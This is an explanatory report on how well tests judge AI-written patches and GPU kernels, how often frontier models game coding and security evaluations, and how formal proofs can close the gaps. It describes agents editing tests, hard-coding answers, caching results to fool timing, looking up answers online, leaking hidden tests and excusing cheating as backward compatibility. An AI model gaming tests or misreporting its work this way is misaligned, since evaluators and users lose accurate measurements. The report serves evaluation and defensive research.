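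An issue can have more than one acceptable fix, so a difference in behaviour isn't always a fault. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51. They note that many issue descriptions are too vague to determine exactly what the software should do.

If the sample is typical, about 74 of the 260 are certainly wrong. Another 23 patches failed the developers' own tests without PatchDiff flagging them, which brings the total to about 11% of all passing patches. If all the unsettled patches were also wrong, the total would be about 31%. Both percentages leave out faults that neither set of tests exposed.

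### Asking the maintainers

A patch can work and still be unfit to use, for example because nobody else can follow the code. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, has studied this twice. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the developers' tests, which it couldn't see, in 38% of attempts. METR staff then read 15 of its patches and found none ready to merge.

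Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. One of the four still had a fault in its main function, three had poor documentation, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. METR estimated that fixing a passing patch would take a person 26 minutes on average, while the original developers had taken 1.3 hours on average to do a task from scratch.

For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four people who maintain three of the SWE-bench projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five models and 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, without being told whether a person or an AI had written each one. They would have accepted only 68% of the human patches.

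METR used that 68% to correct for how strict or inconsistent the reviewers were. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's attempts, the adjusted score is 50%, because 34 is half of 68. METR's averages imply that about 58% of the AI attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, which becomes 33% after the adjustment. The gap between the pass rate and the adjusted merge rate is 24 percentage points.

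The adjustment is based on only 47 patches. With an ordinary margin of error, the true acceptance rate for human patches could be from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. Maintainers would still reject many patches that pass the tests, but the gap is more uncertain than METR's standard error of 2.7 points implies.

The gap also includes patches that the maintainers rejected for poor style, not only those that didn't fix the issue or broke other code. METR expects better instructions to fix many of the style problems. The AI agents had only one attempt, while human developers can revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

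METR also looked for false rejects. Maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 issues, and they would have accepted a patch for only one of those issues.

Neither audit shows whether a model solved an issue or remembered its published solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites increasing contamination as the reason for dropping the benchmark and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. METR's first study had a related problem. In several runs, which METR excluded, the agent found the human solution on GitHub.

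### KernelBench and the softmax problem

GPU kernels are easier to audit than patches to large projects because their correct output can usually be calculated. KernelBench has 250 tasks, of which 100 are single operations, 100 are short combinations of operations and 50 are larger pieces of neural networks. It compares each kernel's output with the reference output on random inputs of one fixed size. In *KernelBench* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, fewer than 15% of model-written kernels were both correct and faster than PyTorch. By early 2026, several systems could pass most single-operation tasks, and developers were competing mainly on speed.

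Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, examined whether passing kernels were correct. They reviewed generated kernels, reran suspicious ones on other inputs, and planted faults in simple kernels that they had checked by hand. They give examples of faulty kernels that passed, but do not report a rate.

Softmax gave the clearest examples. As the first section described, KernelBench's tolerance of 0.01 for low-precision numbers lets a kernel pass this problem by returning zeros. The tolerance for ordinary precision is 100 times tighter, at 0.0001, but still far too loose:

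1. The inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1. Softmax first replaces each input *x* with e^*x*, which lies between 1 and 2.72.
2. It then divides each result by the total for its row. A row has 393,216 entries, so the total is at least 393,216.
3. No output can therefore exceed 2.72/393,216, or about 0.0000069. The average is 1/393,216, or about 0.0000025, because each row adds up to 1.
4. An output of zero is wrong by at most 0.0000069, and the tolerance is more than 14 times that.

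Three faulty kernels passed the test. One skipped half of the output positions, and another stored every value one place too far to the right. The third had a *race*, meaning its threads used the same memory without waiting for one another, so the result could depend on timing. When Martínez and Sorensen ran the first two on a smaller matrix, where the correct outputs are larger, the errors reached 0.00077 and 0.00065, which would have been large enough to fail the test.

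Checking that each row sums to 1 would also have caught the half-written output and the zeros. It would probably have missed the shifted values, since shifting numbers along a row hardly changes their sum.

All of this happened on KernelBench v0.1, a revision meant to make the benchmark more reliable. METR had earlier filtered out 43 of the original tasks, some because their outputs were smaller than the tolerance and others because the answer was always the same. For example, one task averaged the outputs of a softmax, which gives the same number for any input. Stanford Scaling Intelligence repaired many such tasks and replaced a few. It also enlarged many of the problems because some kernels had finished too quickly to time accurately. But a longer softmax row has smaller outputs, which makes a fixed tolerance looser relative to them.

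### Correct kernels that the test rejects

The same audit found false rejects. Martínez and Sorensen submitted a textbook matrix multiplication for a task that multiplies a matrix by a vector. It failed, and one output differed from the reference by 53.5.

Martínez and Sorensen attribute the difference to rounding. The textbook kernel adds a long list of products from left to right, while PyTorch adds them in a different order. When they changed the kernel to keep track of what each rounding lost, the largest difference fell to about 0.03. Ordinary precision keeps about seven digits, so an error of 53.5 can build up only if the running totals are very large. Totals that large are hard to reconcile with their description of the outputs as being of order one.

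Five other matrix multiplications failed at a tolerance of 0.0001 but passed at 0.001. They were written in Triton, a language for GPU kernels that by default reduces the precision of numbers before multiplying them, for speed. With this setting turned off, all five passed at 0.0001 but ran much more slowly. Whether the faster versions count as wrong depends on how much accuracy the user needs, which KernelBench's task descriptions don't specify.

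No single tolerance can fix both problems. If it were raised to 0.001, the five multiplications would pass, but so would the shifted softmax on the smaller matrix. The tolerance has to depend on the operation and the size of its outputs.

### A trial with planted faults

Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, tested a stronger checker on 24 kernels. Fifteen were correct, and Sarkar had planted one fault in each of the other nine, copying mistakes that language models are known to make. The checker ran each kernel on 30 random sets of inputs of varying sizes at each of two precisions. It compared the outputs with a reference calculated at much higher precision, using a separate tolerance for each operation. It caught all nine faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. It also made no errors on two additional kernels, one correct and one faulty, or when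 the test was repeated on five types of graphics processor.

Varying the sizes mattered most for catching a faulty softmax. GPU kernels often process a row in blocks of fixed length and fill any unused places with padding. Softmax padding should be minus infinity, which adds nothing to the row's total, but this kernel used zero, which adds e⁰ = 1. For a row of three zeros in a block of four, the correct outputs are one third each, but the kernel counts the padding as a fourth entry and returns one quarter for each.

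The fault disappears when the row fills its blocks exactly. It appeared in none of ten tests with regular sizes and in six of ten with awkward sizes, such as a row of three. A companion paper, *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (2026), compared seven ways of choosing inputs for these kernels. Testing only awkward sizes caught the most faults and raised no false alarms.

Nine faults are too few to show that the checker catches everything. Even if they were a random sample of real faults, the true detection rate could be as low as about 72%. They were not chosen at random, since the same person picked them and built the checker.

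Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Several of Sarkar's planted faults change nearly every output by a large amount. One kernel computes GELU, a function common in language models, but leaves out a factor of one half, so it doubles every answer. For an input of 1 it returns 1.68 instead of 0.84, an error thousands of times larger than KernelBench's tolerance. Sarkar reports that this kernel passed a fixed-size test, but a check at KernelBench's tolerance would have rejected it on any ordinary input. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that the new checker works than it is evidence that existing benchmarks miss these mistakes.

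Natural faults have usually passed some testing already. If an AI agent keeps revising a kernel until it passes the checker, any faults that remain are ones the checker can't detect.

### Right answers from forbidden code

*KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) audited 716 kernels, most of them written by AI, that six existing checkers had judged. It checked whether each kernel gives the right outputs, does the work itself, and is timed on all of that work. A kernel that is supposed to multiply matrices can pass an output test by calling the processor maker's library, but such a kernel is useless to someone who wanted a new one.

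To check whether a kernel depends on a library, auditors rerun the kernel with the library's results replaced by random noise. If the final output changes by more than 0.1%, the kernel depends on the library. They also look for library calls that this test would miss, and they judge any dependence by each task's rules, since some tasks allow a library to do minor steps.

The largest groups were 241 kernels from CUDA-L1 and 229 from Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer. The results below are ranges across the six checkers and cover only kernels that a checker had accepted and for which the audit was conclusive.

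| Finding | Share of accepted kernels |
|---|---|
| Failed the audit for any reason | 56–71% |
| Wrong outputs | 4–10% |
| Forbidden use of a library | 52–68% |

So most of the failures were kernels with no detected error in their outputs. Whether these are false accepts depends on what the task required. Li and colleagues applied their own rule, but the original instructions for these two groups didn't ban all use of libraries for the main work.

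Human reviewers judged kernels without knowing the audit's verdicts, and they allowed library use if it was declared. They estimated the failure rate at 44% to 52%. In a sample from the whole audit, they agreed with about three quarters of the audit's fail verdicts. The reviewers disagreed with each other on 29 of 120 kernels. The audit failed one handwritten kernel that spent 99.6% of its time in the maker's library, but the reviewers passed it because its description said that the matrix multiplications were unchanged.

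*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) found a similar pattern when models had to use a particular kernel language. Kimi K2.6 got 23 operations right, but only 10 of its kernels spent most of their running time in code in that language. Claude Opus 4.7 didn't have this problem. It got 24 operations right, and 26 of its kernels spent most of their running time in the required language.

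The six checkers also wrongly rejected 5% to 12% of the kernels that passed the audit. Li and colleagues compared ways of picking one kernel for each of 232 tasks. With the existing checkers, they chose a kernel for 40% to 91% of the tasks, but 15% to 41% of the chosen kernels were faulty or broke the rules. With their own stricter audit, only one or two of the 62 chosen kernels were bad, but the other 170 tasks got no kernel.

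### Which test closes which gap

Each improvement exposes a different kind of fault, and most leave something uncovered.

| Improvement | What it exposed | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward input sizes | Softmax that counts its padding | Faults at sizes nobody tries |
| Tolerance scaled to the outputs | Softmax of zeros, or half-written | Errors smaller than normal rounding |
| Repeated runs | A kernel that was right only the first time | Faults that need a longer series of runs |
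| Race detector | Softmax with a race | Races in memory the detector doesn't cover |
| Noise in place of library results | Matrix multiplication by a library | Library calls that the tool can't trace |

Li and colleagues set their tolerance by running the reference at ordinary and at double precision. They allow an error of up to four times a value that covers nearly all the differences between the two runs, with a small minimum. For softmax outputs of 0.0000025, the allowance would be around 0.00000001, so a program that returned zeros would fail. They also ran kernels repeatedly and caught one, exp_sqrt, that was correct on the first run and badly wrong on the second and third.

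The race detector, Nvidia's Racecheck, flagged the faulty softmax kernel that had passed KernelBench. It examines only the on-chip memory that a group of threads shares, not the processor's main memory. It also reported races in Nvidia's own matrix multiplications, but Martínez and Sorensen suspect these reports were false alarms.

Nvidia combined several of these measures in *SOL-ExecBench*, a newer benchmark of 235 problems (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026). Most problems use 16 input sizes. The tolerance comes from repeated runs of the reference plus a 25% margin, and the checker rejects an output of all zeros unless the correct answer is trivial. A kernel could still get past the all-zeros rule by returning tiny nonzero numbers, so the tolerance also has to be set correctly.

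Other safeguards protect the timing. Some AI agents had written kernels that stored an answer during the correctness test and returned it during the timed run. These kernels identified a repeated input by its memory address, so the checker now moves the data by 256 bytes before every run. It also checks that nobody has replaced the timing functions, and a language model reads each submission for tricks that the automatic tests miss. These checks flagged 14.5% of the agents' submissions. People review any kernel that would become the new standard for speed.

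Before releasing the benchmark, Lin and colleagues also had an AI agent try to optimise every draft problem, and they dropped those where it found a loophole. This tests the checker against the kind of search it will face. The benchmark also bans the use of several parallel queues of work on the processor, because agents had used them to keep some work out of the measured time. This restricts honest designs too, since some kernels have good reason to use parallel queues.

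A kernel could still contain a deliberate trap. Martínez and Sorensen point out that it is easy to write a softmax that works normally unless certain hidden values appear in the input. If the trap requires two inputs to have exact values, each one out of 16 million possibilities, a random test would trigger it about once in 256 trillion attempts. They argue that only a proof covering every input can rule out such a kernel. Their paper also presents proved versions of all 100 of KernelBench's single-operation tasks, which the section on mathematical proof examines.

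## Measured rates of test gaming by current models

Audits don't usually show whether a wrong design passed by mistake or by exploiting the test. Researchers have measured exploitation directly in two kinds of experiment. In one, the tests contradict the task, so a program that does the task as specified can't pass. In the other, the task is solvable but the agent can read or change the tests, and the researchers check afterwards how it passed.

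### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) contains impossible versions of 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. For example, if a task's description implies that a function should return 4, the test in the *one-off* version requires 5 instead, while the tests in the *conflicting* version require both 4 and 5.

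Each altered SWE-bench test was run on the project's real fix and on an empty patch, and was dropped if either passed. This check was skipped for the contest problems because they had no standard solutions.

Agents could submit up to ten times and saw which tests had failed. Their instructions were not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description. An agent that followed these instructions would score zero.

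GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. OpenAI's o3 passed 49% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%, and the average across all models was 38%. Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used more varied methods, such as returning a different answer the second time a function received the same input.

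A pass proves that the agent broke its instructions or departed from the description, but not that it did so deliberately. In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 was supposed to replace outdated database settings. It let the old setting override the new one, as the altered test required, and described this as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding.

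Some of the passes might be welcome in ordinary work, because an agent that corrects a faulty test disobeys the instruction but may still produce correct software. This kind of disobedience accounts for part of the high rates for Claude models.

### Solvable problems with editable tests

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (*EVILGENIE*, 2025) gave agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, most of which had correct tests. Each agent had ten minutes in a folder containing the test cases and the script that ran them, and could read or edit both. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten. They also monitored the files for changes and asked language models to judge each program, then reviewed the flagged submissions themselves.

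Nine problems were ambiguous because their tests accepted only one of several valid answers or contradicted the description. The table shows on how many problems each agent gamed the tests or took a partial shortcut.

| Agent | Gamed, 145 clear problems | Partial shortcut, same 145 | Gamed, 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 3 | 30 | 3 |
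| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A typical partial shortcut solves small inputs correctly and prints 0 for all large ones, because 0 is often the right answer. Gabor and colleagues call this misaligned behaviour but not reward hacking. Counting it as reward hacking would raise Claude Code's rate on the clear problems from 2% to 23%, so the definition matters far more here than any difference between the agents' counts of one and three.

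Hidden tests alone would have given a less accurate count of test gaming. Across the three agents, 14 submissions passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. In seven of these the agent had gamed the tests, and in three it had used partial shortcuts, but the other four were genuine attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case.

That problem affects a larger study of newer models. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 30 systems, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests covered one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combined features, as the specification required. Claude Code passed nearly all the visible tests, but its pass rate on the hidden ones was 43 to 48 percentage points lower. The gap tended to be largest on the largest systems.

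Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking. Some of it was reward hacking, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up stored answers to the visible tests. But an agent that doesn't game the tests would also leave a gap if it struggled to make features work together, and weaker models had larger gaps. The gap is good evidence that visible tests overstate quality, but it doesn't measure how often agents game them.

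### Counts from ordinary evaluations

Evaluators have also looked for gaming in runs that weren't designed to provoke it. Gabor and colleagues cite METR's 2025 finding that o3 reward-hacked in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in only 0.7% on HCAST, a broader set of software tasks. For GPT-5, METR found 18 cases in 789 runs (2.3%) across the two sets.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST reviewed transcripts of AI agents' work from its earlier evaluations. It used a language model to search them for cheating, and people confirmed each successful case. Of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini passed five by fitting its code to the tests, and o3 passed two by looking up later versions of the code. The review found no successful cheating of either kind by GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. On Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles with hidden answer strings,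 it found that GPT-5 looked up the answer online in three cases and o3 in one.

Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and none succeeded. On SWE-bench, o4-mini edited the tests in eight tasks, but this had no effect because the scoring system restores them before grading. The counts don't reliably rank the models, because some benchmarks had different numbers of runs for each model and the search could miss cases.

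NIST counts a solution as cheating if the evaluator didn't intend it, even if no written rule forbids it, because it still distorts the score. This includes looking up an answer, whereas EVILGENIE mainly counts hard-coded answers and altered tests.

Newer models still try to get around the rules. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes security tasks in which a model must find a hidden string without leaving a defined part of the system. A language model checked each transcript for forbidden or out-of-scope actions. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives the following rates.

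| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These rates include failed attempts, and AISI treats them as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some attempts. The GPT-5.4 rate is based on 67 of 475 runs, so its margin of error is about three percentage points either way. The differences between the three OpenAI models could therefore be due to chance. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less often.

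Even a modest number of exploits can make a measurement unreliable if they occur on the most informative tasks. METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete in half of its attempts. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (with a range from 13 to 11,400) when it excluded the runs with cheating. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It had detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

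### Kernels tuned to the benchmark

A kernel can also detect a benchmark's settings and run a special fast version for them. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), a workshop study, examined kernels that language models had repeatedly revised for speed on Apple's Metal graphics platform. The search produced 53 kernels that were faster on the benchmark's own settings, but for 16 of them (30%), the gain didn't carry over to a setting kept out of the search.

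After the search, one cryptographic kernel ran 8.14 times as fast as the starting version on the benchmark settings. On the held-out setting, it fell back on its general code and ran at 0.90 times the original speed. This may not matter to an engineer who will only use the benchmark settings, but the 8.14 figure would mislead anyone else.

Three of the task descriptions accidentally disclosed the held-out setting. For one of them, Google's Gemini wrote a branch for that setting, so the held-out test measured the branch's performance instead of how well the kernel generalised. Disclosure didn't always invalidate the result. Claude Opus 4.7 tuned another kernel equally for each of three announced sizes, and according to the study, its 6% held-out gain was genuine.

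The proposed remedy is a held-out test with settings the model can't list in advance. For example, an evaluator could draw the sizes at random from a wide range after the search has finished. The 30% is a rough estimate. Even if the 53 kernels were a random sample of such work, the result would be compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 44%.

### Why the rate varies so much

GPT-5 appears in several of these studies, so its results show how much the rate depends on the setting.

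| Setting | Runs in which GPT-5 gamed the test |
|---|---|
| Contest problems with clear tests | 0.7% |
| METR's research and software tasks | 2.3% |
| Contest problems with one wrong test | 2.9% |
| Ambiguous contest problems | 44% (4 of 9) |
| SWE-bench tasks with conflicting tests | 54% |
| SWE-bench tasks with one wrong test | 76% |

Both sets of tasks were impossible, so although an agent has more reason to game a test when no honest solution can pass, that can't explain the difference between 2.9% and 76%. The contest agents saw the tests but had no tools for editing them, while the SWE-bench agents could edit whole projects. Most models gamed more when they had more tools, but on contest problems GPT-5 stayed near zero even with editing tools.

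How often models game a faulty test may also depend on the kind of fault. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models are more willing to hard-code a valid alternative answer than a wrong one. That would explain why GPT-5 often gamed the ambiguous problems but rarely gamed contest problems with wrong answers. However, nine problems are too few to confirm this.

In ImpossibleBench, agents gamed the tests more often when the original SWE-bench task was easy than when it was hard. This may be because an agent needs to understand a large project before it can find a shortcut.

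Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, which rewards a model for answers that score well. They used eight settings, including a data-entry job with an empty task file and a sales job with an unreachable quota. The later model in each pair gamed more often, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. For one pair, the training between versions also included another method, so reinforcement learning may not account for that whole difference.

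Letting a model reason for longer had a smaller effect. Overall, each model tested gamed tests more at high reasoning effort than at low effort, but the difference was often within the margin of error, and each model gamed tests less at high effort in at least one setting.

### Clearer instructions and a way to stop

Zhong and colleagues tested whether different wording would reduce gaming on the conflicting tasks. Their loose instructions forbade changes to the tests and asked for a program that met the specification. The strict instructions also told the agent to look for faulty tests and to stop if it found one. In a separate trial, they added a command the agent could use to end the run and ask for human help.

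| Change | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions, contest problems | 92% → 1% | over 85% → 33% | not compared here |
| Strict instructions, SWE-bench | 66% → 54% | not compared here | 55% → 50% |
| Command to ask for help, SWE-bench | 54% → 9% | 49% → 12% | much smaller effect |

The strict wording didn't significantly change scores on the original contest problems, and the command to ask for help lowered scores relatively little on the original SWE-bench, so both are reasonable to try first. But a command to stop helps only if the agent notices that the task is faulty and chooses to use the command.

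Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found similarly uneven effects. In the data-entry job, telling models to skip any task they couldn't do reduced gaming to below 3% for every model except Grok 4, which fell to 7%. A similar option worked less well on programming problems with an incorrect test. Forbidding the specific exploit nearly eliminated gaming in the sales job but had less effect on the programming problems. In practice, engineers can use such an instruction only if they already know about the exploit.

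Clearer rules also make gaming easier to identify. NIST found that its earlier instructions did not forbid searching online for Cybench answers, while another rule was too broad and banned reasonable research. Rewriting the rules reduced false alarms when a language model reviewed the transcripts.

### Hidden and read-only tests

Hiding the tests reduced passes on the impossible SWE-bench tasks to nearly zero. Part of that drop was expected, because an agent can't easily match a wrong answer it has never seen. Hiding the tests also lowered scores on the ordinary tasks, because agents could no longer use them to improve honest work.

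Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them and restored the ordinary scores. This worked especially well against Claude Opus 4.1, which gamed the tests mostly by editing them. Agents could still read the tests and write special cases for them.

A compromise is to show the agent some tests and hide others for the final check. In EVILGENIE, no submission that hard-coded answers to a clear problem passed all the hidden tests, but three of Claude Code's partial shortcuts did. The hidden tests were a random sample of the original test set, so they had some of the same gaps as the visible ones.

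Hidden tests also need protection from the programs being tested. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about a hidden test set.

Models with internet access can also look up the answers. According to NIST, the company Scale AI found that blocking a site that hosts many benchmarks lowered models' performance by about 15%. NIST now runs coding evaluations offline, but still allows software installation and selected sites for security tasks, since human specialists use these too.

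### Judge models and their false alarms

A language model that reads the finished program can catch gaming that passes the tests. As a judge in EVILGENIE, GPT-5 caught 10 of 12 confirmed cases and raised three false alarms among 296 other submissions. Both misses were on coding problems that had an incorrect test. The judge didn't see the test cases, so code written to match the test's wrong answer looked like an honest mistake.

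AI judges caught a smaller share of test gaming on larger projects. In ImpossibleBench, they caught 86% to 89% of it on contest problems. On the larger SWE-bench projects, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50%, and Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. In some of the cases the judges missed, the model being judged had given a plausible explanation, such as backward compatibility.

False alarms are a problem for judges too. Gabor and colleagues report that METR's judge missed 16.7% of gamed runs and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest ones. With 18 gamed runs among 789, those rates mean 15 correct flags and about 35 false ones. A person who reviewed all 50 flagged runs would find that 30% were gamed, but would not have to read the other 739 transcripts.

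NIST made its reviewers more reliable by giving them the intended solution and examples of what to flag and what to ignore. It also combined the verdicts of several models. These measures require knowing what a proper solution looks like, which is harder for a new circuit than for a published software fix.

Asking the agent whether it cheated is less reliable. AISI reports that in the security tests, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and some called forbidden actions acceptable. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, and some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

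### Finding loopholes before the agent does

An evaluator can also search for loopholes in advance. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three frontier models to pass 1,968 computer tasks without doing the work. The models succeeded on 323 (16%). This measures how many tasks have loopholes that models can find when told to look for them, not how often models would exploit them without being asked.

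One instance of Gemini 3 Flash attacked a checker and another repaired it. After each repair, a test confirmed that the checker still accepted an honest solution. Stronger models that couldn't see the checker's code then attacked the repaired version.

| Benchmark and attacker | Successful attacks before | Successful attacks after |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% | 0% |
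| Terminal Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 17% |

KernelBench was easier to repair because its single-operation tasks share one checker, so a repair for one task could protect the rest. For the same reason, the final attacks targeted only one task, a matrix multiplication. Terminal Bench covers more varied computer work, and its tasks need different checks. When given descriptions of known exploits, the stronger attacker still had a 39% success rate there after the repairs, down from 50%.

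The repairs can also introduce false rejects. On KernelBench, Zhong, Segal and colleagues checked each repair against only the reference solution, and the repaired checker blocked a legitimate way to load custom GPU code. The reference solution still passed because it didn't use that method. On Terminal Bench, they instead had a language model solve each task honestly. This produces more varied solutions, so it is more likely to expose an overly strict checker.

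## Mathematical proof of designs: how it works and how far it has got

A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs. Like the processor in the first section, it has too many cases to test one by one, so even a huge test suite covers only a sample of them.

A *formal proof* covers every input by reasoning about whole groups of inputs at once. The algebraic proof that (a + b)² equals a² + 2ab + b² works the same way, since it holds for all numbers without anyone trying them. To prove something about a circuit or program, engineers need an exact specification, a mathematical model of how the design behaves, and software that checks the argument.

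### Comparing two circuits

For circuits without memory, equivalence checking can work like this:

1. Connect both circuits to the same inputs.
2. Add gates that compare the outputs, so that one extra wire carries a 1 whenever any output differs.
3. Translate the whole arrangement into a logical formula.
4. Ask a *SAT solver* for an input that puts a 1 on that wire. A SAT solver is a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a formula.
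5. If the solver finds such an input, it is a counterexample, and anyone can confirm it by simulating both circuits. If the solver establishes that no such input exists, the circuits are equivalent.

A one-bit selector is small enough to check by hand. It has two data inputs, *a* and *b*, and a switch *s*. The output should be *a* when *s* is 0 and *b* when *s* is 1. The reference design is (*a* AND NOT *s*) OR (*b* AND *s*). Suppose an AI proposes two replacements:

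- Version 1: (*a* AND NOT *s*) OR *b*
- Version 2: *a* XOR (*s* AND (*a* XOR *b*)), where XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ

Version 1 fails on only one of the eight possible inputs, *s* = 0, *a* = 0, *b* = 1, for which the reference correctly outputs 0 and version 1 outputs 1. Both circuits contain (*a* AND NOT *s*), and if this shared part is 1, both output 1, so they can differ only when it is 0. The reference then outputs (*b* AND *s*) and version 1 outputs *b*, which differ only if *b* is 1 and *s* is 0. With *s* at 0, the shared part equals *a*, so *a* must also be 0.

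Version 2 has no counterexample. If *s* is 0, the part in brackets is 0 and the output is *a*. If *s* is 1, the output is *a* XOR *a* XOR *b*, which is *b*. These two cases cover all eight inputs, and they would also cover a selector between two 64-bit numbers, which has 2^129 possible inputs.

A SAT solver searches in a similar way. It fixes a value, works out what follows, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. Modern solvers also record the cause of each contradiction, which lets them skip other combinations that would fail for the same reason.

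### Circuits with memory

Most useful circuits store values in registers, so their output depends on earlier inputs as well as current ones. They can also run for any number of clock cycles. *k-induction* covers all of those cycles with two checks:

- The property holds in the first *k* cycles after the circuit starts.
- Whenever the property holds for *k* cycles in a row, it also holds in the next one.

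The solver makes a copy of the circuit for each cycle, connects the copies in sequence, and looks for an exception to either statement.

Suppose a two-bit register starts at 0 and alternates between 0 and 1. Its logic would also take 2 to 3 and 3 to 0, but the register never reaches either value. An engineer wants to prove that the register never holds 3. With *k* = 1, the second check fails because 2 satisfies the property but leads to 3. This is a false alarm, since the register never holds 2. With *k* = 2, the proof succeeds because only 2 leads to 3 and no value leads to 2, so no sequence of two values can lead to 3.

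If the register could also stay at 2, a larger *k* alone wouldn't help, because the register could hold 2 for any number of cycles before moving to 3. The tool would have to exclude repeated states, or someone would have to prove separately that the register never reaches 2.

To compare two circuits with memory, the engineer checks the property that their outputs match. False alarms then come from combinations of states that the two circuits never reach together.

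### Why a proof can run out of time

Each extra cycle adds another copy of the circuit to the formula, and no known method solves every such formula quickly. Even RISC-V International's *From Simulation Bottlenecks to Formal Confidence* (2025), a blog post promoting a company's proof tools, says that proofs for complex, data-heavy designs tend not to finish unless engineers simplify the problem first.

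Other proof methods have the same difficulty. One compares two circuits by building a *decision diagram* for each, which is a graph of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. If both diagrams ask the questions in the same order and contain nothing redundant, equivalent circuits have identical diagrams. But building a diagram can take exponential time even when the finished diagram is small, as Müller, Qayyum and colleagues explain in *Automation of Polynomial Formal Verification using Large Language Models*.

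Language models have written proofs that limit how much work it takes to verify three types of adder. Software first measured the work for adders of several widths and fitted a formula to the results. The models then wrote scripts to prove that the formula was an upper limit. Nine of GPT-5's ten scripts succeeded on all three adders, compared with seven of GPT-5.1's. With such a limit, an engineer knows in advance that a check is feasible, though adders are among the easier circuits to verify.

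An equivalence check can therefore end with a proof, a counterexample or no answer. Running out of time is not evidence that the design is right or wrong. A company that accepts only proved designs will reject some correct ones because their checks ran out of time.

### Stating what a program must do

Proofs about programs usually start from a *precondition*, which states what must be true before the program runs, and a *postcondition*, which states what must be true when it finishes. The proof shows that every run that meets the precondition also meets the postcondition.

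Martínez and Sorensen illustrate this with a textbook kernel that multiplies matrices *A* and *B* to produce matrix *C*. Each thread computes one entry of *C* by multiplying the numbers in a row of *A* by the matching numbers in a column of *B* and adding the products.

The preconditions require the matrices to be in the graphics processor's memory and to have the stated sizes. The number of entries in *C* must also be a multiple of 1,024, because the program launches threads in blocks of 1,024 and rounds the number of blocks down. If *C* were 50 by 50, the program would launch two blocks, or 2,048 threads, for 2,500 entries and leave 452 of them uncomputed. KernelBench tests its square multiplication task only at 4,096 by 4,096, which fills the blocks exactly.

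The postcondition is that every entry of *C* equals the right sum of products. The proof has three parts:

1. Each thread has permission to read *A* and *B* and to write one entry of *C*. No two threads can write to the same entry, so there is no data race. The verifier also checks that every access falls inside its matrix, which is part of *memory safety*.
2. After any number of steps, a thread's running total equals the sum of the products so far. This is true at the start, when the total is zero, and each step keeps it true by adding the next product. At the end, the total is therefore the complete sum.
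3. By the precondition, the threads cover every entry of *C*, so the whole matrix is correct.

The verifier turns these claims into formulas and passes them to an *SMT solver*, which extends SAT solving to arithmetic and other kinds of reasoning. One proof covers all sizes that meet the preconditions.

### Proving kernels after a model has written them

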